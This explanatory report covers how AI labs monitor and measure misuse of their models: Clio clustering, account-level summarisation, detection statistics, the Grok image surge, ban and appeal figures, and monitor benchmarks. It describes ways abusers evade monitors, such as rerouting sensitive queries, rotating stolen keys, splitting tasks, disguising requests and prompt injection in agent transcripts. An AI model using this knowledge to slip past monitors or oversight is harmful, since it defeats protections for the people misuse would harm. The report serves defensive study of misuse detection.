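OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model when it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff can then read conversations that a classifier has flagged. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. This is fair to an honest company with one bad user, but it also warns a dishonest company that its conversations may be read.

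### Customers behind customers

Platform investigators usually looked for one person behind many accounts, whereas an AI lab often has many people behind a single business customer's account. OpenAI makes API customers with zero data retention responsible for their own users' conduct. Anthropic lets businesses send it profiles of their end customers, but a business that wants to hide its customers is unlikely to describe them honestly.

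Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A lab that treats such an account as a single person can miss that hour among everyone else's work, and if it bans the account, it bans all the customers.

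End users sometimes don't know which model they are using. The Chinese lab Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. A study of who uses a model, and for what, would therefore include people who never chose it.

Cloud resale puts still more of the evidence outside the developer's own systems. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their own services. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company processes the data, and any retained conversations stay in its environment. In June 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, required customers who wanted to use certain models to agree first that it could share data with the model's developer. In its November documentation, Anthropic says only that the data stays with the cloud provider, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's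 own investigators can examine.

The rules can also be unclear. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and could not tell how much the developers' contracts with cloud companies and other distributors changed those policies.

### Stolen keys and models that run elsewhere

An API key works like a password that a company's software sends with every request. Someone who steals one gets free use of the model and appears to the lab as an established customer. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The hacker's software switched between keys, so its requests blended in with the owners' requests.

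The owner of a stolen API key may notice an unusual bill, but there are no friends to report the theft, as there can be when a Facebook account is hijacked. The lab can also compare new requests with the customer's normal use. For example, a shop that has only ever asked for product descriptions has no obvious reason to start probing other people's websites. Under zero retention, however, the lab may have no record of the shop's earlier requests.

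Abusers can also send only the harmless part of their work to a closely monitored model. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The platform's developer then changed the software to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if one of those questions reached Claude. To Anthropic, a change like this would look like an improvement, because the account would send fewer dangerous requests and receive fewer refusals.

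Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, which leaves the lab no traffic to monitor. A consultant probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the platform ran on local computers with local models. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's engineering help to the consultant but could not shut down the platform.

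## How can a lab notice a new misuse or a shift in use?

A classifier finds only the kinds of misuse that someone has defined. When OpenAI began to let outside developers use its API in June 2020, its staff expected propagandists to ask GPT-3, its language model, for misleading political content. They also expected people to write malware with Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI designed its guidelines and detection tools for such risks. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, and that their purposes ranged far beyond disinformation. Some used the model for spam that promoted dubious medical products, and others used it to role-play racist fantasies.

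OpenAI may also have been wrong about what form propaganda would take. People in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited the length of GPT-3's answers. A pilot study suggested that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that the greater risk could be short posts that make misleading content look popular. It was also slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

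With so few reports from victims, a lab has to find unfamiliar misuse in its own traffic.

### Grouping conversations without a list of harms

Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this purpose. It works in five steps, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*:

1. Claude reads each conversation and summarises what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Clio also records simple facts such as the language and the number of turns.
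2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The analyst chooses k, which can be in the thousands.
4. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
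5. Claude helps arrange the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a broad heading such as writing and work down.

Suppose 300 accounts ask for search keywords about mattresses, each in different words. A search for matching text would find nothing, but summaries of the requests would be almost the same, so k-means would probably group them. An analyst who had never thought about mattress spam would then see a surprisingly large cluster about mattresses.

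For ordinary research, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes any whose description contains private information. These precautions would hide an abuser with a single account, so Anthropic switches them off for safety investigations. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a cluster to the accounts behind it and read flagged conversations. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone because of a Clio cluster. The privacy protections can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted chats in a local copy of Clio and made it reveal medical details from other chats, which were synthetic.

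In late September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to identify a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. Each conversation was acceptable on its own, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. Clio also revealed a cluster of accounts that used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and others whose owners were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their format enough to evade a simple text search.

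Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for gaps in Anthropic's classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters that Claude rated high but the classifiers rarely flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, for example, although Anthropic's rules forbade them. Because this method treats Claude's rating as correct, it can't reveal misuse that Claude also fails to recognize. Claude and the classifiers might both have missed the dating-app fraud, since each chat looked like ordinary companionship.

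### How far to trust the clusters

To test the whole system, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 ordinary topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. On a similar set with 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The test itself may explain part of the drop, because Claude did not readily write the harmful examples and some of the topics overlapped.

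People also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations about several subjects, where Claude sometimes left out some of the user's requests. It tended to keep the more harmful requests, which makes these omissions less serious when the purpose is to find abuse.

These results show that Clio is good at sorting conversations into broad topics, but not how often it would find a small new kind of misuse, because each topic in the first test had nearly 1,000 conversations on average. K-means assigns every conversation, however odd, to a cluster. If six people ask about an unfamiliar fraud, their requests may end up in a cluster with 94 questions about online payments, and the cluster's title will probably describe those 94. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme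 misuse and can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

### Many actions by one account

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. Nobody could tell from a single click whether the request came from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Anthropic's staff also expected the new ability to bring harms they had not thought of.

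Hierarchical summarisation has been used to examine single accounts in depth, whereas Clio looks across many. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how it works. Claude first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). The original interaction can include screenshots and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into a single prompt. From them Claude writes a report on how the account is being used, rates the potential harm and cites the interactions that support its conclusion.

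A reviewer reads the report first. If it appears to describe a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The random sample is useful because Claude might cite only the few interactions that fit a mistaken theory. When staff checked individual summaries, they rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm.

Anthropic gave Claude a list of harms to look for but told it to flag other plainly harmful behaviour as well. Claude flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not specifically cover. This is better evidence that the method can find something new than a high score on known topics would be, although one example is weak evidence of how often it does. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful behaviour Anthropic had seen by then was a limited amount of advertising spam on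 online marketplaces.

The method normally examines one account at a time, so an operator can weaken it by spreading work across more accounts. In the Bangladeshi fake-news operation, each account's report would have covered only a few batches. That might still have been enough to expose the operation, because the operator openly called the work fake news. A more careful operator's batches might stand out only when compared across accounts, as Clio does.

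Researchers have since applied the clustering approach to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Hodoscope* (2026) summarises what agents do and groups similar actions to reveal unusual behaviour before anyone has written a rule against it. Once people see a pattern, they can build an ordinary monitor for it.

### What ordinary use looks like

To recognise a change, a lab needs to know what people normally do with its model. Some of that knowledge comes from economic research. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so a monitor that compared Saturday with Friday would detect a large shift every week. The report also found that requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and that requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5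 a.m.

Earlier editions of the index each sampled seven days of conversations. One edition used data from November 2025, and the next used data from 5 to 12 February 2026. A surge that started in late December and ended in mid-January would have appeared in neither. Anthropic now samples conversations every day and can follow changes by the hour. The index is meant for economists, but a safety team needs the same kind of continuous record.

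Ordinary use also changes over time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic on Claude.ai in three months. OpenAI tracks similar figures for ChatGPT's individual plans in a series called Signals, which *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) introduces. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing tasks at work. A lab that still used last year's baseline might mistake documentation from new hospital customers for medical spam.

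Studies of ordinary use sometimes turn up misuse by accident. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR design their own studies with Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some of the categories described prohibited activities, and the company passed them to its Safeguards team.

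The studies left out business and API customers. Anthropic's June index does include its direct API traffic, and its safety staff run Clio on some of that traffic. But those runs can also leave out customers with zero-retention agreements, so a lab may know least about what is normal for some of its largest customers.

### When is a rise more than chance?

Suppose that a lab draws a random sample of 100,000 conversations every week. One category has long averaged 200 of them, and this week it has 260. If the conversations are independent of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical size of a chance variation) is the square root of the average:

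Standard deviation = √200 ≈ 14.1

Rise = (260 − 200) / 14.1 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations

Chance alone would produce a count of 260 or more less than once in 30,000 weeks, so something has almost certainly changed.

Now suppose another category normally averages 2 conversations a week and rises to 6. Chance would produce 6 or more in about one week out of 60, even though a tripling sounds more alarming than a 30% rise. If the lab tracked 1,000 categories of this size, about 17 would reach 6 or more in an ordinary week.

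Even the rise to 260 is less certain if the lab has only one earlier week to compare it with. Both counts then vary by chance, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(200 + 260), or about 21.4, and the rise shrinks to 2.8 standard deviations. Repeated use by the same people also makes the rise less certain. If the sampled conversations came in groups of four from the same accounts, the standard deviation of the weekly count would double from about 14 to about 28, and the rise from a known average of 200 would be only 2.1 standard deviations. A lab should therefore count accounts as well as conversations.

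Sampling also hides small campaigns. If the lab handles 100 million conversations a week, its sample contains one in 1,000, and the rise from 200 to 260 would represent about 60,000 extra conversations. A campaign of 500 conversations would have a 61% chance of not appearing in the sample at all. Even if the Bangladeshi operator's 100 or so batches had all fallen in the same week, the sample would have had a 90% chance of missing them all.

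The lab could analyse all 100 million conversations, but an analyst could easily overlook 100 batches scattered among them. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, which comes to about $49,000 for 100 million. They assumed conversations of 1,000 tokens, and an agent's session can be far longer, which would raise the cost.

Narrowing the search first may help more. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio only on those. If a similar filter for South Asian politics kept 20,000 conversations, the 100 Bangladeshi batches would make up 0.5% of them. But someone has to choose the subject, so a filter works best when the lab already has some idea of where trouble might appear.

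### Innocent reasons for a surge

Statistics can show that use has changed but not whether the new use is abusive, and even a very large rise can be harmless. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They dropped sharply two days later. In a category that normally has 200 hits, the same increase would bring the count to 1,600, which is 99 standard deviations above normal.

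Product launches are harder to interpret because they attract both honest users and abusers. Anthropic's February 2026 sample coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so a difference from November could reflect the new model, a gradual change in customers or both. For METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic chose a period that included days before and after a model release. A safety team could do the same, though it shouldn't dismiss a rise just because it followed a launch. Anthropic ran Clio on computer-use conversations after the feature launched in October 2024 because it expected unfamiliar misuse.

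A price change can alter who uses a model without changing how each person uses it. If an API becomes much cheaper, companies may start to send it large, repetitive jobs that they couldn't afford before, such as describing every product in a catalogue. In a cluster of summaries, these jobs could look a lot like the search-engine spam. A price rise could make a category shrink even though the people who remain use the model as they did before.

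News also changes use across whole categories. In the months before the 2024 elections, Clio's clusters included many harmless requests to explain the political system, and some that staff investigated further. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic's rules prohibited this, but it was very different from a covert influence operation.

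A change in how a lab measures use can by itself produce an apparent surge in misuse. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude, when asked to name a problem in every conversation, will name one even where nothing is wrong. The instructions for describing clusters also slightly favour descriptions that make harm clear, and the results can overstate how serious it is. Anthropic removed one set of results from Oxford's study because it suspected that a badly phrased question had made them misleading. A lab that rewords its questions or changes the model that answers them should run the old and new versions on the same conversations before comparing results from different months.

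An analyst has to examine the requests within the category to tell a surge in tax questions from a spam campaign. The number of accounts may not help, because both can involve thousands. Taxpayers ask about different incomes and family circumstances, in their own words, and stop after the deadline, whereas the search-engine spammers used many accounts to ask for much the same thing.

### Grok and the edited photographs

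Around the turn of 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of real women and children. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that requests to remove clothes, add bikinis or change poses began arriving in large numbers in late December. Grok posted the results publicly from its own account on X.

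The press had reported this kind of misuse months before it surged in December. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a 404 Media article from May 2025 about Grok undressing women in public on X. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the surge to 29 December, when X offered its users a feature for altering photos.

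Outsiders quickly noticed the misuse of Grok. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images the group studied showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. X knew by then or very soon afterwards, since its Safety account posted a statement at the start of January. *Ofcom investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok AI sexual deepfakes* (Cress and McMahon, 2026) reports that X was still referring journalists to that statement on 12 January.

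The British regulator Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, although The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that others could still edit images. Late on 14 January, xAI announced restrictions for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026).

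The company imposed its first limit 11 days after 29 December and the wider one after 16 days. Both came more than seven months after the article in May. Detection appears to have taken a few days at most, so most of the delay came afterward.

Even the wider restrictions left gaps. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) describes reports that the changes covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok assistant in X. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear.

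The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, measured the scale of the problem with a random sample. With help from AI, it examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had produced from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The Center also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children, which corresponds to about 100 in the sample.

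The New York Times estimated that at least 41% of the posts in a nine-day period contained sexualised images of women. The margin of error for a sample of 20,000 is less than one percentage point, so chance can't explain the gap between the two figures. The Center counted men and children as well as women, and the newspaper described its estimate as conservative. Two monitors can therefore report very different levels of the same abuse because they define it differently.

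By either estimate, a few xAI employees could have recognised the problem in an afternoon without a sophisticated monitor. Grok was producing about 420,000 images a day on average, and a random sample of 1,000 would have contained more than 400 sexualised ones. In mid-January Ofcom was still trying to establish what had gone wrong.

Outsiders could measure the surge only because Grok posted its images in public. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the standalone Grok app could still undress real people after the January restrictions. Images that users made there and kept private would not have appeared in any sample of X posts, so xAI would have had to find that misuse in its own records.

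## How are false alarms and missed cases counted?

The misuse of Grok was easy to see because it was so common. Most of the misuse that labs look for is far rarer, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose that a lab has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its monitor catches 90% of the abusive accounts, so it flags 900 and misses 100. The monitor also has a false positive rate of 1%, which means that it flags 1% of the innocent accounts:

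Innocent accounts flagged = 1% × 9,999,000 = 99,990

Precision = 900 / (900 + 99,990) ≈ 0.9%

Here more than 99% of the flags are wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 1%. If the lab cut the rate to 0.01%, the monitor would flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, and precision would rise to 900/1,900, or about 47%. If the lab then banned every flagged account, slightly more than half of the bans would be wrong.

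Precision depends on both the monitor and how common the abuse is. If 100,000 of the 10 million accounts were abusive, the original monitor, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would have a precision of about 48%. This is one reason a lab can't expect to match SynchroTrap's precision of 99% or more just by copying its method.

### A second, costlier check

A lab can keep the cheap monitor and use slower, more expensive checks only on the accounts it flags. Suppose a larger model reads each flagged account's history, confirms 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly confirms 2% of the innocent ones. A human reviewer with the same error rates then examines the accounts the model confirmed.

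| Stage | Accounts examined | Abusive accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor | 10,000,000 | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Larger model | 100,890 | 855 | 2,000 | 30% |
| Human reviewer | 2,855 | 812 | 40 | 95% |

At ten minutes per account, the human review would take about 480 hours. Without the larger model it would take about 16,800.

The lab gains this precision but misses more abuse, catching 81% of the abusive accounts instead of 90%. No later check can recover the 100 that the cheap monitor never flagged. The calculation also assumes that the three stages make unrelated mistakes, but a security consultant testing a client's website may look like a hacker to both models and to a hurried reviewer. Later checks therefore help most when they use different information, such as the customer's contract or payment history.

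OpenAI said in its EU report for 2024 that when a classifier detects a possible image of child sexual abuse, the company temporarily removes the image and a human moderator decides whether it is illegal. A wrong flag does limited damage because the moderator can restore the image.

Facebook's engineers could also raise precision by restricting where a classifier applied. Stein and colleagues found that a classifier that was inaccurate across the whole site could be excellent on a narrower part of it. A lab could similarly run a malware classifier only on accounts used to write code, where malware should be more common.

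### When is it worth waiting for a better classifier?

Facebook's engineers put speed ahead of accuracy because an attack that affects 1,000 users today could affect 100,000 tomorrow. In their example, a classifier ready today has a 2% false positive rate, and one ready tomorrow has a 1% rate. If those rates apply to the affected users, the first makes 20 mistakes and the second makes 1,000. Waiting a day would produce 50 times as many mistakes and an extra day of spam.

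Engineers had two other reasons to hurry. Another day spent on one classifier kept them from working on other attacks under way, and its training examples became less relevant as the attacker changed tactics.

In Facebook's example, waiting reduces the number of mistakes only if the attack doesn't double overnight. Chatbot misuse often grows more slowly than that, so a lab has more to gain from a second check.

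The harm a mistake does also matters. Facebook could move a wrongly flagged message out of the spam folder, but if a lab wrongly bans a business's API account, the business may have to shut down its product until the lab answers the appeal.

### Responses between ignoring and banning

A lab has options between banning an account and doing nothing. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictive Response Optimization* that researchers have focused too much on classifying accounts as good or bad. At Meta, they built a system that chooses among several responses by predicting how each would affect a particular account.

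Suppose that an account posts both spam and genuine material, and that the company considers one lost genuine post as bad as two spam posts. The predictions for the next two weeks might look like this:

| Response | Spam posts | Genuine posts lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Show a CAPTCHA | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + (2 × 0.2) = 1.4 |
| Disable the account | 0 | 4 | 0 + (2 × 4) = 8 |

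The CAPTCHA does the least harm. Disabling an account that posts almost nothing but spam would do very little harm and would probably be the best choice.

Meta's system learns these predictions from the results of earlier responses and retrains every day. It sometimes tries a response whose effect is uncertain, because there would otherwise be no data on whether new responses work. Staff set limits on the harm to ordinary users, and the system adjusts the weights to stay within them.

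In 2023 Wilson and colleagues tested the system against scraping, the automated copying of users' data. They randomly assigned about 1.1 million Instagram accounts that classifiers had flagged, half to the new system and half to the existing rules. Over two weeks, the accounts under the new system scraped 59% less, and their owners were active on slightly more days. These owners also filed 12% more bug reports, which Meta treats as a sign of wrongly targeted users, but the increase could be due to chance.

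On Facebook, a similar test reduced scraping by only 4.5%. Instagram's old rule disabled accounts above a certain score and did nothing to the rest, while Facebook's rules already considered factors like the account's age. Meta had also spent less time tuning the new system for Facebook. Much of the 59% probably came from replacing a very crude rule.

The daily retraining also compensated for a bug, introduced by Meta's engineers, that left some users stuck in a check asking for a photo of their face. Within two days the system had stopped using that check because people were no longer coming back. After some scrapers learned to get past a new warning message, the system reduced that message's share of responses from 13% to 4% in about a month.

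AI labs also have intermediate responses. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, limits on access and restrictions on sharing. OpenAI considers how serious a violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. OpenAI's 2024 report describes software that tracks each account's violations and sends automatic warnings before a repeat offender loses access.

Meta's method would be harder for an AI lab to copy in full. Meta could count scraping requests after each response, but a lab usually can't count the victims of a phishing email. A CAPTCHA makes little sense for API customers, whose requests are supposed to come from software. And a lab can reasonably test a mild response on a suspected spammer, but not on someone who seems to be making a biological weapon.

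### How to count what nobody found

No one has a list of the abusive accounts that a monitor missed, but a lab can estimate their number. It can measure how common abuse is in a random sample, as Facebook did, and compare that with what the monitor caught.

Facebook's daily sample of 20,000 accounts worked well because nearly 4% of the accounts in it were abusive. At the lab with 1,000 abusers among 10 million accounts, a sample of that size would contain two abusers on average, and about one sample in seven would contain none. To estimate prevalence to within about 20%, the lab would need roughly 100 abusers in its sample, so people would have to review about a million accounts.

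The 100 abusers the monitor missed are even harder to find. They are spread among 9.9 million unflagged accounts, so a reviewer would have to check about 99,000 accounts to find each one.

The lab can reduce the work by sampling accounts at different rates. It could review one in 10 of the accounts that scored just below the monitor's threshold and one in 10,000 of those that scored lower, then count each abuser it finds as 10 or 10,000 accounts respectively. But because one abuser found in the lower-scoring group adds 10,000 to the estimate, the method is least precise for the kind of abuse that the monitor doesn't recognise. It also can't cover conversations that the lab has agreed not to keep.

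Another way is to compare two detection methods. Suppose the monitor has found 600 abusive accounts and investigators working from outside tips have found 500, with 400 accounts on both lists. The monitor caught 400 of the investigators' 500, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all abusive accounts, there are 600/0.8 = 750 in total. The two lists contain 700 different accounts, so both methods missed about 50. The true number missed is probably higher, because careless abusers are more likely to appear on both lists and careful ones on neither.

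Social media companies have often published simpler figures, such as how many posts they removed and their "proactive rate", the share of removals made before any user complained. Neither figure includes the forbidden posts they missed. If a platform removes 950 posts on its own and 50 after complaints, its proactive rate is 95%, whether there were 1,000 forbidden posts or 100,000. A rise in removals can mean better detection, more abuse or a stricter rule.

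A high proactive rate would mean even less for an AI lab, since so few victims complain to it. Ignoring complaints would also raise the rate, because a complaint that leads to no action is never counted in it. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's form for EU users. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, only one of the 20 reports got a response. The test was small and concerned what ChatGPT told a child, not abuse by other users.

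### What the labs publish

Gahntz (2023) suggested in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* that AI companies might report how often they reject prompts and why. Anthropic now publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. Its reports cover the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). For the second half of 2025, it reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans (Anthropic, 2026). Its latest figures run to June 2026.

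| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned about 0.12% of its bans. Its error rate could be much higher, because more than 96% of the bans drew no appeal. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 47,000 bans were mistakes, compared with the 1,700 that were overturned. The same calculation for the first half of 2026 gives about 1.2 million mistakes, compared with 42,000 overturned bans.

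The higher figures are probably too high, since an innocent person has more reason to appeal than someone who opened 500 accounts to send spam. But an innocent user may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing, and the reviewer who hears an appeal can make a mistake.

The success rate of appeals more than tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned people for different reasons. In August 2025 its page mentioned only violations of the usage policy, but by January 2026 it also listed the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, so the totals may not cover the same things.

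Even a perfect count of wrongful bans would show only the precision of the bans, meaning the share that were correct. To calculate the false positive rate, an outsider would also need to know how many innocent accounts Anthropic has. Calculating how much abuse Anthropic misses would require an estimate of how common abuse is, which these totals don't include.

Social media companies reverse a much larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their moderation and gives users the right to challenge platforms' decisions. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic is more accurate, because the platforms' figure covers removed posts and reduced visibility as well as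 bans.

The result also depends on who hears the appeal. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that an independent appeals body overturned platforms' decisions in more than three-quarters of its rulings. In some of those cases, the user won by default because the platform had not sent the content.

In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026). Unlike the ban totals, this figure is a share of a known whole, but it includes only customers whom Anthropic identified (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026). It also covers breaches of commercial terms, which may have nothing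 to do with dangerous misuse.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, along with government requests for data, but no total for bans or appeals. OpenAI's 2024 EU report has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", which describes staff training and a 42% improvement in a moderation model on an internal test but gives no error rate.

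Even where EU figures exist, they need careful reading. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service and may count several actions against one piece of content. OpenAI calculates the median response time for a broad category by taking the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of their size. If it handled 1,000 reports of one kind in a median of 1 hour and 2 reports of another kind in a median of 99 hours, the category's figure would be 50 hours.

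Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai. Regulators designed the official reporting template for platforms where users publish things to one another, and Anthropic notes that it doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

### How well monitors do in tests

In a test, researchers know which cases are harmful, so they can count the ones a monitor misses. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced a benchmark called BELLS, which includes 990 plain requests, ranging from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. The researchers tested five specialised monitoring products on these requests, and simply asked six general-purpose language models whether each request was harmful.

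GPT-4 did best overall. It detected about 87% of harmful requests, disguised or not, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. NeMo, the best specialised product, detected 86% of the plain ones but had a false positive rate of 19%. LLM Guard had no false positives at all, but it detected only 0.2% of the plain harmful requests, although it recognised 80% of the disguised ones. (The paper's summary table seems to have the headings for plain and disguised requests the wrong way round. These figures follow its more detailed results.)

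Detection rates also varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 detected every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but only 30% of the harmful requests for expert advice. Each subject had only about 30 harmful requests, so these percentages are rough.

At the lab with 10 million accounts, a false positive rate of 1.5% would give a precision of about 0.6%. The rate in BELLS is also per request. If a user sends 50 harmless requests and the monitor's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or about 53%. Real mistakes tend to fall on the same people, such as nurses and security researchers, so fewer users would get a false alarm than this calculation implies, but some would get many.

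Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answered requests that they had classified as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. A separate check can therefore catch harmful requests that the model does not refuse.

All the models in BELLS are now old, and the benchmark didn't test conversations with more than one request. Mariaccia and colleagues also couldn't test the monitors that the big labs use internally.

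*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) covers longer tasks and also considers timing. It compiles about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user divides a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. In others, the agent reads an email or document containing a harmful instruction from someone else (prompt injection).

A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carries out the harmful goal. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data. A flag at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would be too late.

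Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. These are the results for four monitors that ran on the same model, Gemma 4:

| What the monitor judged | Divided tasks caught | Divided tasks flagged in time | Injections caught | Injections flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action, from the current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the 10% limit | – |
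| The agent's current action, with the whole conversation as context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious passages quoted from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation caught more divided tasks than any other monitor, but its accuracy was close to chance on prompt injections, where the user's own intent is innocent. Judging what the agent did worked for both.

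Almost all the badly timed flags on divided tasks came too early. Pramod and colleagues found that the 21 early flags they examined were often on preparatory steps, and one came before anything harmful had appeared. Whether an early flag is a failure depends on what the lab does with it. If the flag stops the agent, the user loses work over something that was not yet harmful. If it only prompts a closer look, the lab might find it useful.

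The same choice affects how to count refusals. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count the flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A lab that wants to find abusive customers would probably count many of these flags as correct, though it would need much stronger evidence before reporting anyone to the police.

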